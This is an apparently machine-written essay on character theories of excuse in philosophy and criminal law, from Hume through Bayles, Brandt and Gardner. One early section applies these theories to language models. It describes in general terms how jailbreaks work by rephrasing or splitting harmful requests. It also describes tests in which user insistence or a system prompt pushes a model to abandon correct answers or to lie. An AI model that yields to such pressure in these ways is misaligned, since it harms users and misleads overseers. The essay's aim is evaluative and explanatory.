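# Character theories of excuse and whether conduct under pressure reveals an AI model's dispositions

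## What an excuse is, and what it means to pressure a language model

An excuse removes or reduces an agent's blame for an act that is still wrong. Familiar examples are threats of violence, great fear and some kinds of mental disturbance. Philosophers and lawyers agree that these excuse but disagree about why. According to the character theory of excuse, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, they excuse because an act done under their influence does not express a defect in the agent's character. According to its main rival, the choice theory, blame depends on choice and a fair opportunity to do otherwise.

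A similar question has come up about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users sometimes find prompts that get a harmful answer anyway. Researchers disagree about whether such an answer shows anything about how the model is disposed to behave.

### Excuse and justification

A robber points a gun at a bank clerk and tells him to open the safe, and the clerk opens it. Agule's *Distinctive Duress* begins with nearly the same case. The clerk's defence is duress, which can work in two different ways.

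A threat can be a justification, which makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. On the usual account, which Agule sets out, this happens when the threat shifts the balance of evils. Giving away other people's money is ordinarily wrong because of the loss it causes them. A death is worse than a loss of money, so a clerk who gives up the money to save his life does nothing wrong.

Now suppose that the safe also holds the home addresses of two witnesses, and that the clerk knows the robber means to kill them. Opening the safe would now do more harm than refusing. He opens it anyway, with the gun to his head. Many people would say that he did wrong but that they couldn't blame him much, because they doubt they would have done better. In this version the clerk has an excuse but no justification.

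In *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, Duff argues that an excused agent, unlike a justified one, acts against the balance of reasons, but in circumstances that would make it unfair to condemn him. Duff adds that someone who offers an excuse accepts responsibility for the act. The clerk admits that he opened the safe and must answer for it, but his answer is good enough to spare him blame. Pleas of insanity and infancy deny that the person was a responsible agent at all, so many theorists call them exemptions rather than excuses. The distinction matters for machines because a language model might be exempt from blame altogether rather than excused.

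The distinction between excuse and justification may collapse. *Excuse, justification and collapse* imagines a witness who lies in court because a mobster has threatened to slash his face. If the law sympathises enough to acquit him, it is unclear why it should not also declare lying under that kind of threat permissible. Any excuse could become a very narrow justification in this way. According to the article, it is doubtful that anyone can decisively block this move within morality without relying on a particular theory of what makes acts wrong. For criminal law, the article answers that a legislature deciding what to prohibit may weigh reasons differently from how a frightened person can fairly be expected to weigh them. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (2022) also questions the distinction, using cases in which duress seems to affect whether the act was permissible.

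The clerk example holds up fairly well against this doubt. Some readers will think he is allowed to put his own life ahead of two strangers' lives. They can add witnesses until opening the safe is plainly wrong, and the gunman's threat will be just as hard to defy.

### Traits and single acts

A character trait is a kind of disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* uses honesty as its example. An honest person has a lasting tendency to tell the truth when asked, across many kinds of situations. Someone who tells the truth to her friends but consistently lies to her parents and teachers does not have the trait.

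The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) describes a virtue as more than regular behaviour. It also includes what a person notices, feels, values and takes as a reason, so a trader who avoids cheating only because he fears getting caught is not honest. The entry therefore calls it reckless to attribute a virtue on the basis of one observed action, or even a series of similar ones, especially when the observer does not know the agent's reasons.

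A dishonest clerk might have opened the safe once, and so might an honest one who was terrified. Agule's paper adds the less obvious possibility that a good trait can produce a wrong act. Human attention is limited, and a good parent sees a danger to his own child sooner and more vividly than he sees other people's interests. Agule describes a father, once an amateur boxer, who watches an older teenager threaten his son at the front door and punches the teenager several times, when appearing in the doorway would have scared him off. The punches were wrong, but on Agule's view they came from the proper working of the sensitivities one wants a father to have. Agule allows that some readers will disagree about the father, but the general point requires only that some wrong acts come from good traits.

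People nevertheless routinely draw conclusions about a person from her acts, and Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?*, treats doing so as part of blame. For Kelly, to blame someone is to judge her morally unreliable and to attribute that unreliability to a lasting feature of her character or dispositions. Two people commit similar thefts, one to pay for a sick child's treatment and the other to buy video games. Both act wrongly, but most people blame the second thief more. Kelly concludes that whether an act is wrong and whether the agent is blameworthy are separate judgments with separate standards.

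### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages.

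In pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document in almost any voice, including a villain's. Post-training narrows this behaviour. Developers train the base model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that people prefer and penalise those they do not. The model learns to refuse harmful requests largely at this stage. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as drawing out and refining one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learns to simulate in pre-training.

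An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights. It adds text, which consists of standing instructions from whoever runs the service (the system prompt), the user's messages, and the model's own earlier replies. The model computes each new word from all of that text. Two users who get opposite behaviour from the same model are using the same weights with different text. So the closest thing a model has to a standing disposition is a pattern in how its fixed weights respond across a range of texts, and a single reply is one point in that pattern.

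Most people use language models only as part of larger systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model such as GPT-5 from a system such as ChatGPT, which combines models with web access, a chat window and other software, sometimes including filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. When a harmful answer reaches a user of a filtered product, both the model and the filter have failed, and the filter's failure isn't evidence about the model's dispositions. An agent is a model inside software that lets it use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that a model's answers about a hypothetical scenario are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model would do if the scenario were real, because the inputs, the available actions and the internal processing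 differ. They call their case preliminary, but it is a good reason to ask whether any harmful output came from a model alone, a larger system or an agent.

### Pressure and adversarial prompting

Adversarial prompting means designing input to make a model do what its developers trained it not to do. A successful attempt is called a jailbreak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such attacks have become harder, though users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

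Jailbreaks are one kind of pressured conduct, which also includes behaviour under threat, inducement, deception or conflicting goals. The pressure can be mild. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) includes two tests of it. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question, the user insists on a different option, and the researchers count how many of its correct answers the model abandons. The other uses statements from an honesty benchmark called MASK. The model affirms a statement when asked neutrally, then receives a system prompt that pushes it to assert otherwise, and the score is the rate at which it lies. Both tests first record what the model does without pressure. Without that baseline, a wrong answer might be due to ignorance, just as we need to know that the clerk keeps the safe shut on other days to tell what effect the gun had on him.

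The comparison with the gun is loose, however. The clerk knows what he is doing and why he shouldn't do it. Splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces hides the harm, so a person tricked this way would plead mistake rather than duress.

### Capability and propensity

AI evaluators separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability, roughly, as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. In their example, a model that could teach somebody to develop a bioweapon but refrains has the capability without the propensity.

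Evaluators have long measured mostly capabilities, and methods for measuring propensities are newer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) starts from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and psychological tests. In its simplest version, the probability that a test-taker with ability *a* solves an item of difficulty *d* is 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. The paper extends models of this type to propensities and tests them on four: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and the habit of offering opinions beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently on tasks, in ways the measurements predicted, so a system can fail because of a tendency even when it has the ability to succeed.

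*PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if they had access to dangerous tools, and puts them under pressure while they work. A model's general capability was largely unrelated to its safety under those conditions.

A jailbreak that yields correct and dangerous instructions shows that the model is capable of producing them. It gives only partial evidence of the model's propensity to do harm. The model tended to comply with that input, but the jailbreak alone does not show whether it tends to do harm on inputs that nobody designed to defeat its training.

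### Two questions about one act

On the character theory, the clerk is excused for opening the safe exactly when doing so expresses no defect of character. Whether he has an excuse therefore depends on what the act shows about him. On other accounts, the two questions can have independent answers.

*Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin 2013) adopts a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson. An act is attributable to an agent when it reflects the quality of her will, but she is accountable for it only if she also had a fair opportunity to avoid the wrong. In the paper's example, a man injures someone out of malice, and it later emerges that a serious mental illness had left him no opportunity to do otherwise. Hard feelings about his malice may be appropriate, but resentment is not. The act is evidence about the man even though he is not to blame for it.

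Kelly gives cases that support the same conclusion, such as that of a prison inmate who brutalises another to avoid looking weak. The attacker acts on purpose and with disregard for his victim, but Kelly thinks he may still have at least a partial excuse. P. F. Strawson and R. Jay Wallace, whom Kelly disputes, hold that an excuse shows that there was no ill will in the first place. If Kelly is right, an excused act can still reveal something bad about the person who did it.

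The reverse also happens. Suppose a cashier who has been honest for thirty years takes a banknote from the till, though nobody is threatening her and she has no great need. She has no excuse, but one theft is weak evidence about her character compared with thirty years of honesty.

The question of blame may never arise for a language model. Accountability in Brink and Nelkin's sense requires the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, and a model without that capacity would be exempt, as an infant is. Whether the model's conduct under pressure is evidence of its dispositions is a separate question. A dog that bites when a stranger stamps on its tail deserves no blame, but its owner still needs to know whether it will bite the neighbour's child. Similarly, the developer of a jailbroken model needs to know how it is likely to behave in other situations, whether or not it can be blamed.

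## Hume, Bayles and Brandt: an excused act is no sign of bad character

The character theory of excuse began as part of an argument about free will. David Hume argued that we can blame a person for an act only when something lasting in that person caused it. Blame therefore depends on acts having causes, whereas many people think that nobody deserves blame for anything if everything we do has a cause. Two twentieth-century philosophers, Michael Bayles and Richard Brandt, developed Hume's idea into theories of when the criminal law should excuse someone.

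### Hume's argument

In *Of liberty and necessity*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume first argues that human conduct is about as regular as the behaviour of physical objects. By "necessity" he means only that like causes have like effects, and that we can infer one from the other. We make such inferences about people all the time. For example, a prisoner with no money or influence tries to break through the stone and iron of his cell rather than persuade the gaoler, because he expects the gaoler to be less likely to give way.

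Hume then turns to blame, observing that anger and hatred are directed at a person and that an act can provoke them only through its connection with that person. Acts themselves are "temporary and perishing". If an act came from nothing in a man's character or disposition, nothing bad remains in him once it is over, and he can't be a proper object of punishment. This leaves room for excuses, since Hume allows that the act may break every rule of morality and religion even though the person is not responsible for it.

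Hume uses the same reasoning to answer believers in uncaused free choice. If nothing in a man caused his crimes, Hume argues, he would be as innocent after the most horrible of them as on the day he was born, because they would be no evidence of his character.

Hume supports this by pointing out that we don't blame people for harm they do in ignorance or by accident, whatever the consequences. He thinks this is because the causes of such acts are momentary and end with the act. For example, a guest who puts rat poison in the sugar bowl, thinking it is sugar, has no trait that would lead her to poison anyone tomorrow.

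We also blame people less for hasty acts than for planned ones. Hume says this is because a hasty temper, though a lasting cause, operates only now and then and doesn't infect the whole character. Finally, repentance wipes out a crime, especially when the person visibly reforms. Hume explains that acts make someone a criminal only as "proofs of criminal passions or principles in the mind", so once the person's mind has changed, the old acts no longer prove anything bad about it.

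These cases are less alike than Hume makes them look. Ignorance removes blame, while haste only reduces it. Repentance comes after the act, and most people wouldn't call it an excuse. A burglar who reforms five years later had no excuse at the time of the burglary. If Hume is right that reforming clears him, blame depends on what a person is like now. A theory of excuse needs only the weaker claim that a person is to blame only if the act came from a defect they had at the time.

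Hume repeated the argument almost word for word in his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748, online at Renascence Editions). In the *Enquiry*, repentance cancels a crime if the person reforms, whereas the *Treatise* says "especially if" the person reforms. Hume also added, in a remark later character theorists often quote, that acts arouse moral feeling only so far as they are "indications of the internal character, passions, and affections", so they can earn neither praise nor blame when they come entirely from external violence.

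External violence covers a man when someone stronger forces his hand onto a lever. It doesn't obviously cover a bank clerk who opens the safe at gunpoint, because the clerk moves his own hand and knows why. Hume discusses fear a few pages later in the *Treatise*, though not as an excuse. He says that an immediate threat of grievous harm makes us greatly afraid, and he counts the love of life among the instincts that nature gives everyone. On this account, the clerk's act comes from something lasting in him. To excuse the clerk, a follower of Hume has to say that an ordinary attachment to life is not a defect.

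### Why blame needs a lasting object

It isn't obvious that blame requires something lasting in the person blamed. A victim can resent an assault for decades, even if the attacker's character has since changed. Kauppinen (2015), in *Character and Blame in Hume and Beyond*, traces Hume's view that it does to his theory of the emotions. Hume thought some emotions arise by association. A comfortable house gives pleasure, and if I built it, the pleasure and the thought of myself combine to produce pride. Blame works similarly. A painful act makes us feel something like hatred or contempt for a person, usually in a calm form, when we connect the act with him and the connection is more than chance.

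Kauppinen shows that this also explains what Hume says about intention. An intention to harm reveals qualities that remain after the act and tie it to the person. But intention matters only because it reveals these qualities. Hume thought we also dislike people for their folly, even though nobody means to be foolish.

Kauppinen suggests that Hume has a second reason to excuse such acts. Blame and punishment are useful because they can change a person's dispositions, and there is little point in trying to change a disposition the person never had. Usefulness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hume also thought it appropriate to blame the dead.

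Later in the *Treatise*, Hume states the requirement more strictly. An act is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of "durable principles of the mind" that extend over a person's whole conduct. Most readers take these principles to be character traits, according to *Hume on Characters, Virtues, and 'Durable Principles of the Mind'*. The stricter wording fits what Hume says about haste. A hasty temper lasts but does not extend over all of a person's conduct, so someone who acts from it gets only part of the blame.

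### Did Hume have a theory of excuse?

Bayles discussed Hume's views in a 1976 article, *Hume on Blame and Excuse*, before he wrote about criminal law. John Bricke, another interpreter, doubted that Hume was committed to this theory of excuse. There is some room for doubt, because Hume mentions ignorance, haste and repentance in a single paragraph defending his view of causation, and he doesn't discuss threats or insanity as excuses there. But Kauppinen collects further remarks from elsewhere in the *Treatise*, including one that nobody regards a mistake of fact as a defect in moral character, and concludes that for Hume the accepted excuses all show that a bad act did not come from a lasting trait.

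The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* contrasts two interpretations of what kind of theory Hume offers. On the classical interpretation, Hume analyses the concepts of freedom and causation, and argues that an uncaused act would be random and could not be attributed to anyone. On the naturalistic interpretation, which Paul Russell defends, Hume mainly describes how moral feelings work.

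Russell (1990), in *Hume on Responsibility and Punishment*, applies the naturalistic reading to punishment. Hume thinks that punishment is meant to benefit society, but that our moral feelings determine whom we may punish and how severely. We can't justly punish a man if we don't disapprove of his acts and character when we consider them, even if punishing him would do good. If he does deserve punishment, it must also serve the public interest. On this reading, an excuse is a fact that stops us from disapproving of the person once we learn it.

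This seems to me-like psychology rather than logic, and Hume's examples support it, since he appeals to how people in fact blame one another.

The link between blame and character is then a general fact about human feeling, and such facts can have exceptions. Kauppinen quotes Russell's own later judgment that the link is "one of the weaker aspects" of Hume's theory of responsibility. Russell also objects that Hume, who treats moral judgment as a matter of feeling, can't properly distinguish voluntary from involuntary acts and qualities. Lustila replies that the passions, as Hume describes them, involve judgment, including a judgment that someone's character deserves praise.

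### Can an act be out of character?

A theory that excuses acts because they don't come from character applies only if there are such acts. Hume's account of human action seems to leave little room for them. In the *Treatise* he imagines a critic who says that people constantly depart from their character and can go from one extreme to another in a moment. Hume answers that physical events surprise us too, and that we then assume a hidden cause. He thinks someone who knew every detail of a person's situation and temper could have predicted the surprising act.

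The hidden cause of a surprising act doesn't have to be a character trait, since Hume says that acts follow from motives, tempers and circumstances together. In the *Enquiry* he imagines a visit from an honest and wealthy friend, and he is sure that the friend won't stab him to steal his silver inkstand. He admits that a sudden frenzy might seize the friend, just as an earthquake might bring down the house. A stabbing in a frenzy would have a cause, but the cause need not be anything lasting in the friend.

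Ordinary lapses are harder to classify. While rushing for a train with a toddler and a baby, Kauppinen once swore at someone who pushed an elderly woman in a wheelchair into a lift ahead of him. He suggests a Humean could say that a person who is mean on a bad day always had that meanness in her, because a kinder person would not have been mean even then.

Hartman and Matheson (2022), in *The Out of Character Objection to the Character Condition on Moral Responsibility*, treat a similar case in the same way. A normally mild professor learns that a journal has rejected his paper and harshly rebukes a teaching assistant. The other assistants say this is unlike him. Hartman and Matheson think a weak or narrow trait, such as a tendency to get angry after a disappointment, can still explain the outburst. They contrast such lapses with acts done in ignorance or under coercion. Oedipus, for example,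 has a full excuse because he did not know that the woman he married was his mother.

This is probably the best way to make Hume consistent. Acts done in ignorance, by force or in a frenzy can be out of character. A lapse on a bad day comes from a minor trait and earns some blame, but less than a considered act would. But the theory then excuses fewer acts than it first seems to.

### Bayles on the criminal law

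Bayles applied the Humean view to criminal responsibility in a 1982 article in *Law and Philosophy*. He starts from the claim that blame is for character traits. A harmful act matters because it can indicate an undesirable trait. The agent is blameworthy if it does and has an excuse otherwise. An excuse is therefore a fact that stops us from inferring the trait from the act, as we otherwise would.

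It follows that whether the act was voluntary doesn't matter in itself. Most lawyers would say that a man who kicks someone during an epileptic seizure is innocent because he couldn't control his leg. On Bayles's view, he is innocent because the kick shows nothing bad about him. Someone who can't stop himself from laughing at a stranger's injury would be excused on the first explanation but perhaps not on Bayles's, because his laughter can still reveal cruelty.

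According to Kauppinen, Hume thought that voluntary control matters only because it usually shows that an act came from the person's character. Hume's explanation for why moralists had come to think otherwise was that people who want to improve society concentrate on what rewards and punishments can change. Rewards and punishments can change what people do voluntarily, but they can't do much about a quality such as prudence.

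Other character theorists keep the requirement that the act be voluntary. Mousourakis (1998), in *Character, Choice and Criminal Responsibility*, argues that only a voluntary act can support the inference to a flawed character. He also assumes that people have some control over their traits and can be at fault for failing to correct them. The involuntary laugh counts against his claim about inference, but his assumption about control answers a question Bayles leaves open, whether it is fair to blame people for traits they could do nothing about.

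Bayles used the theory to explain several parts of criminal law, including *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"), the mental state that the prosecution must usually prove. For Bayles, this mental state supports the inference from an act to a trait. Suppose three drivers each hit a pedestrian. One aimed at the pedestrian, another saw that she might hit someone and sped on, and the third failed to notice the crossing. The injuries may be identical, but the drivers' attitudes to other people's safety differ. Mousourakis grades intention and recklessness by such attitudes, and holds that a worse attitude deserves more blame and more punishment. He concedes that an attitude can be short-lived, so the law relies on a generalisation when it treats a guilty mind as a sign of a trait.

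Bayles concluded that the Humean approach also gives a reason to reject strict liability, under which a court can convict someone without proof of a guilty mind. If a careful shopkeeper sells contaminated milk that no reasonable check would have caught, the sale is no evidence of bad character. The Humean approach also supports the broad outlines of the defence of mistake. A hunter who shoots a man after reasonably mistaking him for a deer shows no indifference to human life, but one who fires at any rustling bush does.

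Attempts are a good test of the theory because they often do no harm. On a character theory, a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket should be judged like a thief who finds a wallet, because he has shown the same dishonesty. Some people have thought that there is nothing to punish in his case, because he tried to do something impossible. The theory works less well when the method is hopeless. Someone who sticks pins into a doll in the hope of killing her neighbour may be as malicious as a poisoner, but she may also be someone who would never use real poison.

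A burglar who forces a window, then thinks better of it and goes home, has already done enough to count as attempting burglary, and nothing he does later can change that. But his change of mind is also evidence about his character, and it weakens the inference from the forced window to bad character. This resembles Hume's point about repentance, but here the change of heart comes before the crime is complete. Leaving because he heard a police siren would not weaken the inference.

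Bayles also offered his approach as a third position in a debate about punishment and treatment. The social scientist Barbara Wootton had proposed that courts consider an offender's state of mind only after conviction, when deciding what to do with him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a leading choice theorist, replied that it is unfair to convict people who had no fair chance to obey the law. A Humean can agree with Hart that conviction should require a guilty mind, but for the different reason that an act done without one is poor evidence of the offender's character.

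### Brandt on motivation

Brandt reached a similar theory of excuse from utilitarianism, the view that we should judge acts or rules by how much they benefit everyone. His account of traits differs from Hume's. Sendor (1996), in *The Relevance of Conduct and Character to Guilt and Punishment*, reports that Brandt's *Ethical Theory* (1959) defines a character trait as a fairly lasting tendency to respond in certain ways, which is a virtue or a vice and is largely within the person's control. In a 1985 essay on excuses in criminal law, Brandt equated character with "standing motivation", the desires and aversions a person has over time rather than passing impulses.

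Brandt argues that the law should not punish someone who breaks a valid law without justification unless the act resulted from a defect in her standing motivation. Mousourakis (2024), in *Character Judgments, Criminal Responsibility, and the Role of Excuses*, explains that for Brandt the legal system determines what counts as a defect. The law against theft implies that citizens should care enough about other people's property not to steal, and a thief shows that he doesn't. Brandt accepts that when a law is bad, the motivation may be defective only by that law's standard. For example, someone who hides a refugee from a persecuting government may lack only the willingness to obey an unjust rule.

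As Mousourakis describes the theory, the law requires enough motivation for an ordinary person of normal resolve to overcome the opposing desires in that situation. That standard explains why duress excuses. A cashier who hands over the takings because a robber will otherwise shoot him may care about his employer's property as much as anyone could ask. If the robber had only threatened to scratch his car, giving in would suggest that he cared too little. A man who knowingly joins a violent gang and later commits a robbery under threats from its members has no defence, because joining already showed a defect of character.

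Brandt adopted this test because he thought it would do the most good. As a rule utilitarian, he assessed whole systems of rules by their effects. He argued that rational, informed people choosing a criminal justice system for their own society would choose one that spares offenders whose acts show no defect of motivation. Punishment hurts offenders, and one of its benefits is that it strengthens their motivation to obey the law. If that motivation was already adequate, punishment hurts them without providing this benefit.

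Hart objected that punishing people with good excuses might still deter others. A murderer who hopes to fake insanity, for example, would have less hope of escaping punishment if courts stopped accepting the plea. According to Mousourakis, Brandt replied that people would learn of the practice and lose confidence in the law, which would do more harm than the extra deterrence did good. Brandt may well be right about most societies, but his reply makes the protection of excused people depend on a prediction about public opinion. Mousourakis thinks Brandt's theory reaches the right result for the wrong reason, since punishing an innocent person is wrong mainly because it is unjust to her. He prefers the traditional character theory for crimes that are also moral wrongs, and allows that Brandt's may work better for regulatory offences, where moral blame is slight or absent.

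Brandt and Bayles agree that an excuse shows that an act did not reflect a bad trait, but they disagree about why that matters. For Bayles, its importance follows from what blame is, whereas for Brandt it depends on which rules would benefit society. They also disagree about control, which Brandt considers part of what makes something a character trait.

Mental illness shows the difference. Suppose that a chronic illness makes a man predictably violent for years, and that his violence explains his crimes. Brandt can say that the violence belongs to his personality but not to his character, because the illness is no vice and he can't control it. Bayles has set voluntariness aside, so he can't excuse the man simply on the ground that he couldn't help what he did. Hume remarks that the acts of mad people are less regular than those of the wise, which might explain why some of those acts reveal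 no trait, but this man's violence is regular. Sendor suggests that a character theorist should distinguish a dangerous character from a bad one. Someone has a bad character only if he is inclined to break the law and able to resist the inclination. This rightly excuses the man, but it makes control part of the theory again.

### From the act to the trait

Bayles wrote about acts that indicate a character trait, while Brandt wrote about acts that result from one. Sendor sorts such formulations using a method from Michael Moore. Sendor and Moore both oppose the theory, and Moore and John Gardner are among its best-known critics. Nicola Lacey asks whether the act expresses the person's settled dispositions. Robert Nozick, like Brandt, asks what caused the act, and holds that an excuse shows it was not due to a defect of character. George Vuoso combines these ideas, holding that an act reflects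 on someone only if his character helped cause it.

Sendor thinks his criticisms apply to every version, so he doesn't choose between them. But the difference matters to anyone judging a person from outside. A miser might refuse out of meanness to lend money to a known swindler, but a generous person would refuse too, so an observer learns nothing about the miser's character from the refusal. An act is good evidence of a trait only when people without the trait would be much less likely to do it. Opening a safe at gunpoint therefore shows little about a clerk's honesty, because honest clerks do it as readily as dishonest ones.

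George Fletcher, a criminal lawyer, gives the inference from act to character a central place in the theory of punishment. He argues that just punishment must match what the offender deserves, and that this depends on what kind of person he is, so punishing him justly requires judging his character. But Fletcher says courts shouldn't examine the offender's whole life, because the state has no business inquiring freely into anyone's moral worth. He admits that inferring character from a single deed is artificial, but accepts this in order to protect the suspect's privacy.

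Lacey's version seems to require more than a single deed, since she writes that it is unfair to hold people responsible for acts that are out of character. Taken literally, this would excuse a man with a spotless reputation who gives in to temptation once and steals a purse. Mousourakis considers the same man and thinks he is plainly guilty. In his view, a character theorist should presume that a harmful act reflects an undesirable trait unless there is an excuse, whether or not the act is typical of the person. That gives the verdict most people want, but then the only evidence that the man is dishonest is the theft that his dishonesty is supposed to explain.

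## Objections to the character theory, and Tadros's revision

A man who steals a purse after a lifetime of honesty is a difficult case for any theory that ties excuses to character. Other critics start from the opposite case, a person with a bad trait who still has a good excuse. The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks the theory is wrong about what character is, and Sendor thinks it misdescribes the criminal law. Gardner later based his own account of excuses on standards of character, while Victor Tadros kept the character theory and revised it.

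### Good people who do wrong

A person of good character can commit a terrible crime, as Finkelstein points out in *Excuses and Dispositions in Criminal Law* (2002). A judge may reduce her sentence slightly because of her past, but the court will still convict her. *The Power of Excuses* gives an example from outside the courts, in which a friend betrays a secret and then points out that she is generally discreet. That may be true, but it isn't an excuse, because we want to know what moved her to tell the secret this time and her general discretion doesn't explain that.

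A character theorist can reply, as Hartman and Matheson do about other lapses, that the betrayal came from a weak or narrow trait. Luvisotto and Roessler, in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*, argue that critics who want to judge single acts without taking any view of the agent's character rely on a "monolithic" idea of character. If character is less uniform, the friend may be discreet about most things but careless about, say, other people's love affairs.

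Anyone can invent a trait narrow enough to fit any act. If one betrayal shows a disposition to betray secrets of that kind, then one act at gunpoint shows a disposition to give in to gunmen, and the theory no longer explains why only the act at gunpoint is excused.

Another reply drops the appeal to long-standing traits. Holly Smith, quoted in *The Power of Excuses*, suggests that an excuse blocks the inference from a wrongful act to a reprehensible motive for it. On this view, the friend's general discretion is irrelevant, and she has no excuse if she told the secret out of spite.

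*The Power of Excuses* offers counterexamples to this version too. A woman loses her temper over a co-worker's obnoxious remarks and pours coffee into his lap. At that moment she wants to scald him, which is a reprehensible motive, yet the provocation may excuse her. A student cheats on a test to avoid disappointing her parents. Her motive is hardly reprehensible, but it doesn't excuse the cheating.

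The student's case is easier to answer. In Brandt's theory, having too little concern for what the law protects is a defect, so a character theorist can say that the student cared too little about honesty, even though she wanted nothing wicked. The coffee case is harder. One could say that provocation only reduces blame, and that wanting to scald a man who has been insulting you is less bad than wanting to scald a stranger. This seems about right, but it turns the theory into one about a person's motivation at the time of the act and leaves out much of what Hume said about lasting qualities of mind.

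The case of the coward raises the opposite problem. A man has given in to bullies since childhood. When a gunman threatens to kill him unless he drives a getaway car, he drives it. We would expect this of him, and his cowardice may even have caused it. If an act is excused only when it did not come from a defect of character, he has no excuse. But nearly anyone would have driven the car, and it seems unfair to blame him while excusing brave people who do the same thing under the same threat.

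Bayles's version of the theory can handle this case. Brave people would also have driven at gunpoint, so we can't infer from the driving that the man is a coward, even if we know from other occasions that he is. A theorist who asks what caused the act has to add that the defect must have made a difference. The man's cowardice made no difference if he would also have driven with ordinary courage.

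Neither reply helps him when the threat is slight. If the gunman had only threatened to shout at him, the obvious explanation would be cowardice, which is no excuse. *The Filtering Role of Crisis in the Constitution of Criminal Excuses* (2004) quotes the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, who wrote in 1987 that being unnaturally cowardly is "the very ground for blaming him". Kadish seems to have changed his mind later.

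### Gardner on cowardly acts

Hume treated acts as signs of something lasting in the mind. In *The Gist of Excuses*, Gardner argues that acts also help make up a person's character. Cowards are people who tend to act in cowardly ways, and their cowardly acts make up their cowardice, much as a team's defeats make up its losing record. One cowardly act doesn't make someone a coward, but it always counts towards whether they are one, even if nothing else corroborates it.

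If this is right, the Humean account of excuses starts from a mistake. It holds that a person with an excuse has done something cowardly, but that the excuse stops us from concluding that she is a coward. Gardner argues that every cowardly act shows its agent in a cowardly light, so a good excuse must show that the act was not cowardly. He thinks there is still something to excuse because the act was wrong, and an act can be wrong without being cowardly, dishonest or cruel. Some wrong acts even reflect well on the agent, such as a thoughtful gesture that gives offence.

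Moore rejects the idea of character this argument depends on. Moore complains that if character is only a tendency to act, it "doesn't say much about the person whose character it is". Someone who shares this complaint will think of cowardice as a lasting state that explains why a person runs away, so running away is evidence of cowardice but can mislead. Gardner replies that the correct view of character, whichever it is, covers everything there is to know about a person in that respect. If that is less than Moore hoped, there may be less to people than Moore imagined.

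A Humean such as Bayles could accept much of this, agreeing that the man who drove the getaway car did nothing cowardly and adding that this is why we can't infer cowardice from what he did. The remaining disagreement is about someone with a record of courage who panics once over a trivial threat. On versions of the theory that look at what is typical of a person, such as Lacey's, her record gives her an excuse. For Gardner, her record isn't an excuse, but if she is properly sorry, it may be a reason to forgive her or show her mercy, which someone with an excuse wouldn't need. Courts often show such mercy at sentencing.

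### What courts judge

Sendor objects that the theory doesn't fit the criminal law. In American courts a person is guilty if she committed a prohibited act with the required state of mind. Her character may serve as evidence that she did so, but the prosecution doesn't have to prove it. After she is convicted, the judge may consider her character for its own sake when choosing the punishment. Jurors who base their verdict on whether the defendant is a good or bad person are ignoring the law.

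The theory conflicts with these rules even where nobody pleads an excuse. Sendor reasons that if an excuse works by showing that something is missing, guilt must require that thing. If excuses show that the defendant lacked bad character, as the theory holds, then guilt of any crime requires bad character.

Finkelstein reaches a similar conclusion by comparing character with liability. People who are chronically ungenerous, or who lie about small things to get ahead, have bad traits, but nobody prosecutes them. A man who robs a liquor store to give the money to charity is still guilty of robbery. The law even treats a wife who helps her dying husband end his suffering as a worse offender than a man who kills his wife's lover in a rage, though her motive is surely no worse than his.

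A character theorist can easily answer the case of the ungenerous people by saying that the state should wait for a criminal act before it judges anyone. The wife is a better counterexample. Someone could answer, following Brandt, that she has less respect for life than the law demands, but it is hard to believe that she has less than the jealous husband.

Sendor's own argument is less damaging than it looks, because a rule can have a purpose that nobody has to prove in each case. Speed limits exist because fast driving is dangerous, but a prosecutor does not have to prove that a particular speeding driver endangered anyone. Similarly, character might explain why the law has the excuses it has, even though no jury decides whether the defendant is a bad person.

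Courts occasionally ask about character directly. Entrapment is a defence for people whom the police pressured into crime. Under one line of American cases, it fails if the prosecution shows that the defendant was "predisposed" to commit the crime anyway. Finkelstein, who rejects the character theory, thinks this is its most convincing example. Sendor finds traces of the theory in the official commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential draft of American criminal law. According to the commentary, someone who kills after certain provocations shows a significantly different deficiency of character from someone who kills without them.

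Gardner adds that courts judge acts by standards of character all the time. In English law, nobody is a thief unless she acts dishonestly. Someone who pockets your cash as a practical joke, or because she thinks you left it out for her, may be childish or presumptuous, but she has not acted dishonestly. A jury can find that someone acted dishonestly without finding that she is a dishonest person. Being a dishonest person requires a tendency to act dishonestly, and the jury has only this act to consider. A theory of excuses might therefore use standards of character without judging the defendant's whole character.

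### The checkpoint soldier

Gardner's own theory is that a person has an excuse when she lived up to what we could properly expect of her. He uses "expect" to mean "demand" rather than "predict". We may predict that a spiteful man will be spiteful, but he can't excuse himself by saying that he has always been like that. A person who acted under a terrible threat has an excuse if she showed as much courage as someone in her situation should have shown.

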